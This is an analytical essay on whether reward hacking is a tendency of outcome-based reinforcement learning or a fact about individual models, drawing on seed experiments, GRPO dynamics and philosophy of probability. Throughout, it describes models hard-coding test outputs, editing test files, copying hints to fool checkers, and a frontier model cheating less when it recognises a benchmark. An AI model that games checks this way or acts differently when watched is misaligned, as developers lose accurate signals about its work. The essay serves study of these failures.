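# Predictions about training procedures and predictions about individual trained models

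## Two kinds of prediction about AI training and what each asserts

A *process-level claim* is about what a training procedure tends to produce, such as "Outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to produce reward hacking." A *model-level claim* is about one trained model, existing or future, such as "The next model will hack its reward." If the next model does not hack its reward, the model-level claim was wrong, but the process-level claim may still be right.

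AI developers make both kinds of claim. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic made a process-level claim when it reported that flawed training environments, which a model can cheat in or cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The same post makes a model-level claim that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a propensity to reward hack, which Anthropic's staff did not detect until late in training. Either claim could be true without the other, since flawed environments could have this effect in general without making Sonnet 3.7 reward hack, and its reward hacking could have had another cause.

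### Procedures, runs and seeds

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from some initial weights, runs the model on data, and adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the model does better by some measure, called the objective. The *training procedure* is everything the developers fix beforehand: the architecture (the layout of the computation), the data, the objective, settings such as the size of each adjustment, and any rule for choosing among runs. A *training run* is one execution of the procedure and produces one trained model.

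Two runs of the same procedure seldom yield the same model, because training involves random choices. Software generates these choices from a number called the *seed*, which determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which answers the model tries, and so which answers training can reinforce. The seed is not part of the procedure, so one procedure can produce many different models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between a single model "artifact" and the procedure that created it.

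Real training does not always fit these definitions neatly. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking during the reinforcement learning of its model Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training, and resumed from an earlier saved copy with altered environments. If the company had a standing rule to do this, the rule is part of the procedure, and claims about what the procedure tends to produce must account for it. If the staff improvised, nobody had described in advance the procedure that produced the model, and a prediction about the original procedure did not strictly cover that model.

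### What counts as reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. *Outcome-based reinforcement learning* bases the reward on the final result, as scored by a checker, rather than on how the model reached it. For programming tasks, the checker is usually a set of tests that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct answers. *Reward hacking* is gaining reward in ways that do not achieve what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

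*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an example of a model writing code to fit specific tests. The task asks for a program that computes a number from the height and width of a grid. The model's program returns 3 for a 1-by-1 grid, 6 for a 1-by-2, 580986 for a 5-by-5 and 0 for every other grid. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. The prompts in this experiment displayed a few example tests, and code that passed them earned full reward even if it failed a larger hidden set. Commercial systems do this too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark on which coding agents can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, recorded explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

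The measured rate of reward hacking depends on how it is defined. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,200 attempts at programming problems in which a model could edit the tests as well as its own code. The model took a shortcut in 16.3% of attempts, mostly by tampering with the tests. The shortcut succeeded in only 2.2% of all attempts, meaning that the visible tests passed while hidden ones failed. The prompt had told the model to get a pass by any means necessary, so neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use. But the sevenfold gap is large enough that a forecast of "reward hacking" could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

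The model-level prediction also needs a frequency. If "the next model will hack its reward" means that it will do so at least once, the prediction is nearly trivial, because a model that hacks on one task in a thousand will almost certainly hack at least once in ten thousand tasks. It is more useful to predict the *behaviour rate*, which is how often one trained model shows a behaviour over a stated set of tasks. This rate also depends on how the model is used. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a model that hacked 96.3% of the time when it always produced its most probable next word, and 85.0% when it drew its words at random according to their probabilities.

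### What "tends to" can mean

The process-level sentence is also ambiguous, because "tends to" can be read in more than one way. To separate the readings, we need a second quantity, the *run probability*, which is the probability that a run of the procedure yields a model with a stated property, such as hacking on more than half of some fixed set of tasks. A clean model is one that lacks the property.

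| Reading of "tends to produce reward hacking" | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Most runs | The run probability of a hacking model is above one half | A run probability of one half or less |
| High average | The behaviour rate, averaged over runs, is above a stated level | An average at or below that level |
| Comparison | Hacking is more frequent than under a named alternative method | The alternative yields as much hacking, or more |
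| Growth | Hacking becomes more frequent as training continues | A level or falling rate over the course of training |
| Generic | Hacking is characteristic of the method, with exceptions | Hacking turns out to be an accident of particular runs or set-ups |

Few experiments repeat a training run often enough to test the claim about most runs. Jiang and colleagues did so on a small scale, training a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on short Python problems with ten different seeds. The prompt showed one test and withheld the others, and the reward depended on passing the visible test, with a small deduction for longer code. A model counted as hacking if the share of problems on which it passed the visible test exceeded the share on which it passed all the tests by more than 0.3. After 120 training steps, seven of the ten models met this criterion. The other three had not learned the task.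 Two had collapsed and passed almost nothing, and the third counted as honest but passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and the full set of tests on none.

In the same experiment, two of ten models hacked when the researchers subtracted a penalty for suspected cheating from the reward, compared with seven without the penalty. This result isn't conclusive, because a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time if both procedures were equally likely to produce a hacking model. One of the two also barely exceeded the threshold for hacking, with a difference of 0.333.

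A comparison can be correct even when hacking is rare under both methods, say in 2% of runs against 1%, so it gives little guidance about the next model unless someone also predicts the rate itself. It can also be correct only because one method's models fail at the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of a method for preventing reward hacking, cautions that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. In a longer experiment by Jiang and colleagues, ten models under one penalty had stopped cheating altogether after 360 steps. The penalty would look successful from hacking rates alone, but the models left the solution file empty in 90% of their attempts.

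Single runs are a poor basis for comparing methods. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their written reasoning. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, the effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third. The runs differed from each other more than the two objectives did. Someone who had trained only one model per objective might have attributed a difference to the reward when it came from the seed.

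The growth reading concerns the course of a training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks this course with the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that the checker should have rejected. If acceptance rises while true correctness falls, the model is learning the checker's mistakes. Deng and colleagues instead track the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. For their main test, they trained ten models from different seeds under each of eight procedures. Because onset varied from run to run, they forecast a probability distribution over onset steps for each procedure rather than a single step. The variation was large enough that when they used five runs of a procedure to predict the median onset of the other five, the prediction was off by about 24% on average.

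A claim of growth can be true of a procedure even when nearly all of its finished models are clean, if training stops early enough. The number of steps is one of the settings that developers fix before training, so 100 steps and 400 steps of otherwise identical training are two different procedures, and their run probabilities may be very different.

### The generic reading

The remaining reading gives no number. Linguists and philosophers use the term "generics" for sentences such as "tigers are striped", which express a generalisation about a kind without saying how many members fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples in which truth is only loosely related to frequency. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, though fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it, while "Books are paperbacks" is false, though more than 80% of books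 are. Causal sentences work the same way, and *Generic Causation* points out that "smoking causes cancer" does not mean that all smoking causes cancer. "Outcome-based reinforcement learning produces reward hacking" reads naturally as a generic, and a speaker who means it that way will not withdraw it on finding a trained model that does not reward hack.

Some accounts of generics do use probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ariel Cohen holds that a generic can be true in two ways. Either an arbitrary member of the kind is more likely than not to have the property, or it is more likely to have it than an arbitrary member of the relevant alternative kinds. These correspond closely to the readings "most runs" and "comparison". Cohen also requires homogeneity, which means the probabilities must hold in every salient subdivision of the kind. This requirement is meant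 to explain why "bees are sterile" sounds false even though most bees are sterile workers, since queens are not sterile.

The condition matters here because "outcome-based reinforcement learning" names a large family of procedures, and the quality of the checker is an obvious way to divide it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared flawed checkers with an exact one. In every replication run with one flawed checker, the model ended up with less true reward than it did under exact-reward training. A checker that measures exactly what the developers want leaves nothing to hack. Cohen's account therefore counts against the general sentence and allows only a narrower one about flawed checkers. But there is also experimental evidence for Cohen's critics, since adults readily accepted generics about properties confined to one subdivision of a kind, much as people accept "ducks lay eggs"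 although only females do.

People can probably make predictions about AI without settling the dispute about generics, but the dispute does show that "reinforcement learning produces reward hacking" is a weak premise for a forecast. If a generic can be true when one member in a hundred has the property, then someone who accepts that sentence is committed to almost nothing about the next model. Predicting what that model will do requires the run probability, or the behaviour rates of the models that the procedure yields.

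### Equal averages, unequal forecasts

These two quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose every model trained under procedure A hacks on 30% of tasks, while under procedure B three models in ten hack on every task and the other seven never do. The average behaviour rate is 0.3 under both procedures, since for B it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

Every model trained with procedure A hacks on 30% of tasks, so a forecaster who knows the procedure can correctly predict the next model's rate. Under procedure B, 30% of models hack on every task and the rest never hack, so a forecast that the next model will hack on 30% of tasks is always wrong. The best yes-or-no forecast for B is that the next model will not hack, which is wrong three times in ten. The chance of a hack on any single task is 0.3 under either procedure, but the chance that the next model hacks on both of two tasks is 0.09 under A, if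 hacks on the two tasks are independent, and 0.3 under B.

The run probability depends on the property the forecaster has in mind. If a hacking model is one that hacks on more than half of its tasks, the run probability is 0 for A and 0.3 for B. If the threshold is a tenth of tasks, it is 1 for A and still 0.3 for B. So whether "most runs yield a hacking model" is true of procedure A depends on a threshold that speakers rarely mention.

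Actual training sometimes looks much like procedure B. In the ten-seed experiment of Jiang and colleagues, the gap between passing the visible test and passing all the tests was between 0.88 and 0.98 for the seven hacking models and below 0.09 for the other three. With the penalty added, the gaps were more spread out, and most were between 0.08 and 0.33.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar clustering in what models can do. They took a small pretrained language model, reset its last layers at random, and continued its training with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, one cluster of models scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they had not learned the answer format. Another cluster scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Resetting the last layers takes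 less compute than training 80 models from scratch but is only a substitute for it, so the result is only suggestive for full-scale runs. But the researchers also saw two clusters in small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. They also point out that an average can improve either because more runs succeed or because the successful runs do better. Similarly, a rising average for hacking may mean that more models hack or that the same number hack more often.

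### A procedure with run probability 0.7

As a simple case, suppose that each run of a training procedure has a 0.7 probability of producing a hacking model, that the runs are independent, and that "hacking model" has an agreed definition. Ten runs will produce seven hacking models on average. The probability that all ten models hack is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028, so the probability that at least one does not hack is about 0.97.

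A developer who trains ten models with this procedure should therefore expect to see at least one clean model, and that model would not be a counterexample to the tendency. Ten clean models out of ten would be strong evidence against the tendency, since with a run probability of 0.7 that would happen about six times in a million. A single hacking model does not establish the tendency, because a procedure with a run probability of 0.05 also produces one occasionally.

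The example also shows why a rule for choosing among runs has to count as part of the procedure. Suppose the developer trains five models and releases a clean one if there is one. If the developer's tests can tell clean models from hacking ones, the released model hacks only if all five do, and the run probability drops from 0.7 to about 0.17. Each of the five models still has a 0.7 chance of hacking, so "The next model will hack its reward" is likely to be true of the next model trained but unlikely to be true of the next model released.

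Suppose two people make predictions the day before a run of the original procedure, which has no such rule. One says that the procedure tends to produce hacking models, and the other says that the next model will be one. The first claim seems to be true already, before any model exists, perhaps because of a physical tendency in the training set-up, which philosophers call a propensity. The second claim is harder to assess. If the present state of the world does not settle whether the next model will hack, the prediction may be neither true nor false yet. That would matter for the sociologist Robert Merton's account of self-fulfilling prophecies, which requires them to be false when people first make them.

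## How outcome-based reinforcement learning comes to favour reward hacking

Researchers can support the claim that a training procedure tends to produce reward hacking by training many models and counting how many hack. They can also examine how each training step changes a model and work out which answers become more common. The second method can support the claim before anyone has trained a model, and researchers can also use it to predict when the claim should fail.

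### One prompt with three kinds of answer

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most open reasoning models. The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

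Suppose that on one prompt a model has a 0.2 probability of giving a correct answer, a 0.1 probability of giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a 0.7 probability of giving an answer that the checker rejects. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.3. If we skip dividing by the standard deviation, which only rescales the step, both kinds of accepted answer have an advantage of 0.7 and rejected answers have an advantage of −0.3. The simplest update rule multiplies each probability by one plus its advantage.

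| Updates | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Hacked share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | one third |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.170 | 0.490 | one third |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.240 | one third |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.314 | 0.058 | one third |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | one third |

This rule is a version of replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which types with above-average fitness become more common. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives closely related equations for GRPO.

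Wrong accepted answers more than triple, from 10% of all answers to 33%. The hacked share stays at one third, because each update multiplies the probability of both kinds of accepted answer by the same factor. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition, since correct answers also become far more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses a stricter test, which requires correctness to fall as reward rises. That cannot happen while the hacked share is constant; the share would have to grow fast enough to outweigh the gain from rising acceptance. An exact checker would still have done better, bringing the model to 100% correct answers on this prompt.

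*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that the share stays constant under any update that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. It also stays constant in the best possible result of training with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour. In that case, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so answers with the same reward get the same factor. On this account, reinforcement learning acts as a filter that makes accepted answers more common without changing the mix among them.

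The result depends on the checker accepting the same wrong answers every time. Suppose instead that it accepts any wrong answer at random, one time in eight. At the start, rewarded wrong answers still make up 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 of all answers, but a wrong answer now earns 0.125 on average, while a correct one earns 1. The advantages are −0.175 for wrong answers and 0.7 for correct ones, and correct answers eventually take over completely. Rad and colleagues generalise this with a quantity J, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. When they trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

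Actual training is sometimes less robust to noise than this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Still, random errors mostly slow learning and do not give the model a particular trick to learn.

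### Starting frequencies

Training changes a language model's probabilities indirectly, by changing the scores from which they are computed. If each answer in the example has its own score, ordinary gradient ascent raises that score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Common accepted answers gain more because the model produces them, and is rewarded for them, more often. The correct answer's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the wrong accepted answer's at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The ratio of correct to wrong accepted answers therefore initially grows by about 7% per unit of training time. If the starting frequencies were swapped, the ratio of wrong accepted to correct answers would grow at the same rate.

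*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a general condition for the hacked share q to grow:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in which to change the weights to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The first term, called leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative and increases with the hacked share. When each answer has its own score, the first term is −1 and the squared length in the second is 2. The condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0, so the hacked share grows only if hacks make up more than half of accepted answers, and it shrinks when q is one third.

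In the same paper's simulations with a simple learner, the outcome also depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start of training. When the share was 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10%, it rose for as long as the simulation ran.

### Tricks that work on many prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so reinforcing an answer to one prompt can make it more likely on others. This can favour reward hacking because a trick such as editing the test file may earn reward on thousands of programming problems, while the correct solution to one problem is usually wrong for another.

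Suppose a model tries a trick equally often on every prompt and has an average pass rate of 0.3. The trick has an advantage of 0.7 on prompts where the checker accepts it and −0.3 on the rest. If the checker accepts it on half of the prompts, its average advantage is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the trick becomes more common. If the checker accepts it on only a tenth of them, the average is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the trick becomes less common, even on prompts where it works. In general, the average advantage is the fraction of prompts on which the checker accepts the trick minus the pass rate. A trick can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, as the pass rate rises. For example, if the trick works on half of the prompts, its average advantage falls to −0.1 once the pass rate reaches 0.6.

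Li and colleagues derive this rule under simplifying assumptions. Their fuller version gives a prompt more weight if the model often tries the trick on it and updates on it strongly affect behaviour on other prompts. They caution that other effects of training are about as large, so the rule indicates a direction but does not predict where a run will end.

To test the effect, they trained a very small network, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. They held the number of the checker's errors fixed and varied how many problems shared a wrong number, with ten seeds for each setting. Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong number worked on only one problem, their share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong number worked on all 64, the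 share ended at 16% on average. One seed that reached 56% raised this average considerably, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting point.

The increase was much clearer with larger steps. When the researchers tripled the step size, the hacked share for the universal trick rose in all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the trick that worked on only one problem still became rarer. At the two largest step sizes, even that trick became more common in every seed. The direction of the change thus depends on the step size, which developers may choose for quite different reasons. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that learning on one problem could not affect another, the hacked share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong number. This is good evidence that shared weights caused the difference.

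A five-seed experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows a similar shift in a language model with half a billion weights. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending. The researchers first taught the model to give 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacks rose from half of the accepted answers to about 98%. If each answer had its own score, hacks and correct answers would have stayed equally common. The shift fits the explanation from shared weights, since copying the hint works on every prompt, while the correct replacement differs from one prompt to the next.

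### Which errors a model exploits

The number of errors a checker makes is a poor predictor of how much hacking it will cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and added it at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an exact checker. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

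Across many trigger phrases, accuracy collapsed when the starting model used the phrase often and gave worse answers than average when it did. Phrases that were rare at the start and came with poor answers faded away, because the checker's reward for correct answers discouraged them. Models also ended up less accurate when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

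Open-ended questions have no exact answer to check, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader and one with a strong grader. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check whether the answers really met the criteria that the grader had newly credited. Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

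Each combination was run only once, so these results cannot show how much would change with another seed, although larger models trained against the weak medical grader followed the same pattern. Even with a strong grader, Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw the answers without the criteria preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. They attribute this to the criteria leaving out part of what makes an answer good.

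*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained a model to explain access-control decisions, such as why a system had blocked a request. This setting allows a more exact comparison because a program could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. One flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough facts and did not penalise irrelevant ones. In one run, the model went from citing six of the ten available facts to seven or eight. The flawed checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With exact rewards, the true score rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

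Other flaws in that experiment had different effects. A checker with slightly outdated rules did no measurable harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Heavy random noise lowered the model's true score below its starting point but did not teach it to pad its explanations. When the reward depended only on whether the final decision was right, almost every answer earned full reward from the beginning. In 137 of 150 steps there was no difference in reward to learn from, and the explanations got slightly worse. Under this outcome-based reward, training stalled, but the model did not learn to hack the reward. The damage from the exploitable checker was 0.218 in the original set of runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replications with other software and models, and the researchers could not explain the gap.

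### When hacking does not grow

A model cannot hack a checker that tests for exactly the intended result, but such checkers are rarer than they seem. Gupta and Joshi point out that even a program that verifies mathematical proofs checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

Hacking may also fail to grow when the checker has many errors. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python problems. One set of runs used each problem's original tests, about three on average, and the other used roughly a hundred generated tests per problem. Each set had five seeds and ran for 400 steps. The weaker original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than models trained on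 the generated tests. Two other model families gave similar results.

Zhang then examined the programs that the weak tests had wrongly rewarded. Nearly half contained real bugs, and the model had already been writing the same wrong programs before reinforcement learning. Their share of rewarded programs stayed roughly constant from the first training steps, much as in the worked example. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in Zhang's tests were specific to individual problems, so no single trick could spread from one problem to another. However, their own small network suppressed such errors instead of keeping their share constant, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

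Demonstrations of good behaviour can suppress a hack even when it works on every problem. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can earn reward by rewriting the test file. Under ordinary outcome-based training, the hacking rate exceeded 96%, even with KL penalties. The researchers then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the first model's solutions from a set of demonstrations, and multiplied the original reward by the discriminator's estimated probability that a solution was a demonstration. Hacking fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks.

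This method works because a hack no longer earns as much as a correct answer, so its success does not count against a claim about training on the checker's reward alone. The failure of the KL penalties is harder to reconcile with the filter account, which implies that the penalties should preserve the starting mix of hacks and correct answers. But that prediction describes the best possible end point of training, and a real run, which takes a limited number of steps with shared weights, may finish far from it.

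### Evidence from frontier models

For the largest models, the evidence comes mainly from developers' reports and from tests of finished models, which do not isolate the effect of the reward. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other kind of misaligned behaviour. This is only indirect evidence for the mechanism, because post-training includes other methods besides reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers in which reward hacking learned in production training environments generalised into broader misalignment.

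In its 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. The company said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. The account of shared weights gives a reason to expect this to help, since removing them reduces the fraction of prompts on which a trick earns reward.

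The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On a benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But in one task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Its low cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise tests.

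Even a real decline in reward hacking would not refute the claim that outcome-based reinforcement learning favours it, because the newer models come from different training procedures. Developers have changed their environments and added other kinds of training. A fair test would compare models trained with and without exploitable rewards, keeping everything else the same.

### What the claim must specify

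The evidence supports the process-level claim only if the checker consistently rewards some wrong answers as much as correct ones and no other part of the reward offsets this. The starting model must also produce those wrong answers often enough for training to reinforce them. Under these conditions, training can make the wrong answers more common because it makes accepted answers in general more common.

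Hacks will displace correct answers only if they start out more common than correct answers or work on enough prompts for shared weights to favour them over the whole course of training. Anyone predicting this must also state the step size and the length of training, since both can change the result, and whether the prediction is about the frequency of hacks among all answers or only among accepted ones.

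Training can reinforce a hack only if it finds it, which depends partly on chance. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, an answer with a starting probability of zero can never become more common. Suppose a hack has a probability of one in a million and a training run samples 500,000 answers. If nothing else makes the hack more likely, the run has about a 61% chance of never producing it, and so of never rewarding it. Another run of the same procedure may find it early and reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used ten seeds to train models on mathematics problems, with a language model judging the answers. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

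## Propensity: what could make a claim about a training procedure true

Five collapses in ten runs is a frequency, and it describes runs that have already happened. A process-level claim also covers runs that have not happened, and researchers make such claims even about procedures that nobody has run. A record of results cannot make a claim like that true, but some philosophers of probability think that a propensity of the set-up can.

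### From sequences to the conditions behind them

Karl Popper introduced the propensity interpretation of probability in 1957 and developed it in a longer paper in 1959. He had previously accepted the frequency interpretation, which equates an outcome's probability with its share of a long sequence of events. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), which he mostly wrote in the 1950s, Popper gives what he considered a decisive argument against the frequency interpretation.

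Suppose a loaded die comes up six a quarter of the time, and a long sequence of throws with it includes two or three throws with a fair die. The frequency interpretation gives each fair throw a 1/4 probability of coming up six, because it belongs to a sequence in which a quarter of the throws are sixes. The correct probability is 1/6. Treating the fair throws as a separate sequence doesn't help, because the share of sixes in two or three throws can't be 1/6.

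The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose a developer's records cover 1,000 runs, of which 998 used a procedure with a run probability of 0.7 for hacking models and two used a stricter checker that lowers it to 0.1. The expected share of hacking models in the records is 0.699. That number is wrong for the two strict runs, and the share among those two runs alone can only be zero, one half or one.

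A frequency theorist can solve the problem by admitting only sequences that repeat the same *generating conditions*, such as throws of one die in one manner. Popper argues that this apparently small repair amounts to abandoning the frequency interpretation. The probability now depends on the conditions, so the conditions must have a tendency to produce sequences with the right frequencies. An event can then have a probability even if its generating conditions occur only once.

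Popper compares propensities to Newtonian forces, which physicists cannot observe directly but use to explain accelerations. A force depends on the relation between at least two bodies, and a propensity likewise belongs to a whole arrangement. A penny is less likely to land heads on soft sand, where it can come to rest on its edge, than on a tennis court. Similarly, a training procedure's tendency to produce hacking models depends on the starting model and the step size as well as the checker.

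### Long-run propensities

Popper sometimes described a propensity as a tendency to produce frequencies and sometimes as a tendency to produce a single outcome, and his successors developed these into separate theories. Donald Gillies defends the first, long-run version. *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle, 2004) states it as the view that an outcome has probability *p* if and only if the kind of set-up that can produce it has a disposition to do so with relative frequency *p* in a long run of trials. A disposition is a property that an object has even when nothing brings it out, as sugar is soluble even in a dry jar.

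On this view, the procedure with run probability 0.7 has a disposition to yield hacking models in 70% of runs over a long series. The disposition belongs to the repeatable set-up, here the training procedure. This suits process-level claims because the number of actual runs does not matter. A procedure that nobody ever runs can have a run probability of 0.7, just as a die that nobody throws can have a probability of 1/6 of landing on six.

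The long-run view is much less informative about one run. Its probability describes a series of trials, and Eagle points out that applying it to a single trial requires another assumption. On this view, saying that tomorrow's run has a 0.7 chance of producing a hacking model means only that the run is of a kind that would produce hacking models 70% of the time. The run also belongs to other, narrower kinds, which may have different frequencies. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these kinds the reference class problem.

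### Single-case propensities

Ronald Giere, James Fetzer and David Miller attribute propensities to individual trials. Fetzer (1974), in *Statistical probabilities*, finds that this view and the frequency interpretation differ in how they connect probabilities to frequencies. In Eagle's statement of the single-case view, an outcome of a trial has probability *p* if and only if the trial's actual set-up has a tendency of strength *p* to cause it. Tomorrow's run would then have its own tendency of strength 0.7 to end in a hacking model, even if the developer never ran the procedure again.

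It is hard to say where the set-up of one training run ends. The computers, code and data clearly belong to it, but the power supply and the engineers who could stop the run may belong to it too. Giere therefore attributes the propensity to the entire state of the world at the time, as Popper did in his later work.

If a propensity depends on the whole state of the world at the time of a run, it fits that run exactly but is no longer a property of the training procedure. Suppose a run has a tendency of 0.9 to produce a hacking model on half of all occasions, and 0.5 on the other half. Over many runs, about 70% of the models will hack, although no single run has a tendency of 0.7. To get 0.7 for the procedure, we have to average over the two kinds of occasion, weighting each by its probability, and something has to make those probabilities true as well.

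Counting hacking models may not reveal the difference. If each run independently occurs on one kind of occasion or the other, the probability that all ten runs produce hacking models is still about 0.028. If all ten runs occur on the same kind of occasion, perhaps because they use the same batch of chips, the probability rises to about 0.17.

D. H. Mellor's version avoids part of this problem. He holds that every trial displays the propensity in full, whatever its outcome. A trial does so by having a physical property that justifies a certain distribution of degrees of belief over the possible outcomes. Each run of the 0.7 procedure, including those that yield clean models, would thus have a property that makes 0.7 the right degree of belief that it will yield a hacking model.

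Mellor adds a principle of connectivity, under which things with different chances must also differ in some other property. If a coin favours heads, for example, something about the coin or the toss must be asymmetrical. Likewise, if two training runs have different tendencies, something else about them must differ, such as the data or the checker. Runs that are alike in every relevant respect have the same tendency, so a claim about individual runs can again support a claim about the procedure. Eagle objects that we can learn which respects are relevant only from a theory backed by frequencies. This is a problem for Mellor's attempt to define probability. Experimenters can accept it, because they already find out which respects matter by varying one setting at a time and comparing frequencies.

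### The circularity objection

The word "propensity" helps define probability only if we can explain the word without mentioning probability. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, argues that Popper could not do this.

We usually explain a disposition by describing what would happen under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. If training runs are independent, we can't explain the 0.7 procedure in the same way, by saying that 70% of its models would hack if someone ran it many times. Every sequence of outcomes is possible, including one in which no model ever hacks. The probability that between 60% and 80% of the models hack is only about 70% in ten runs and about 98% in a hundred, and it stays below 100% however many runs there are.

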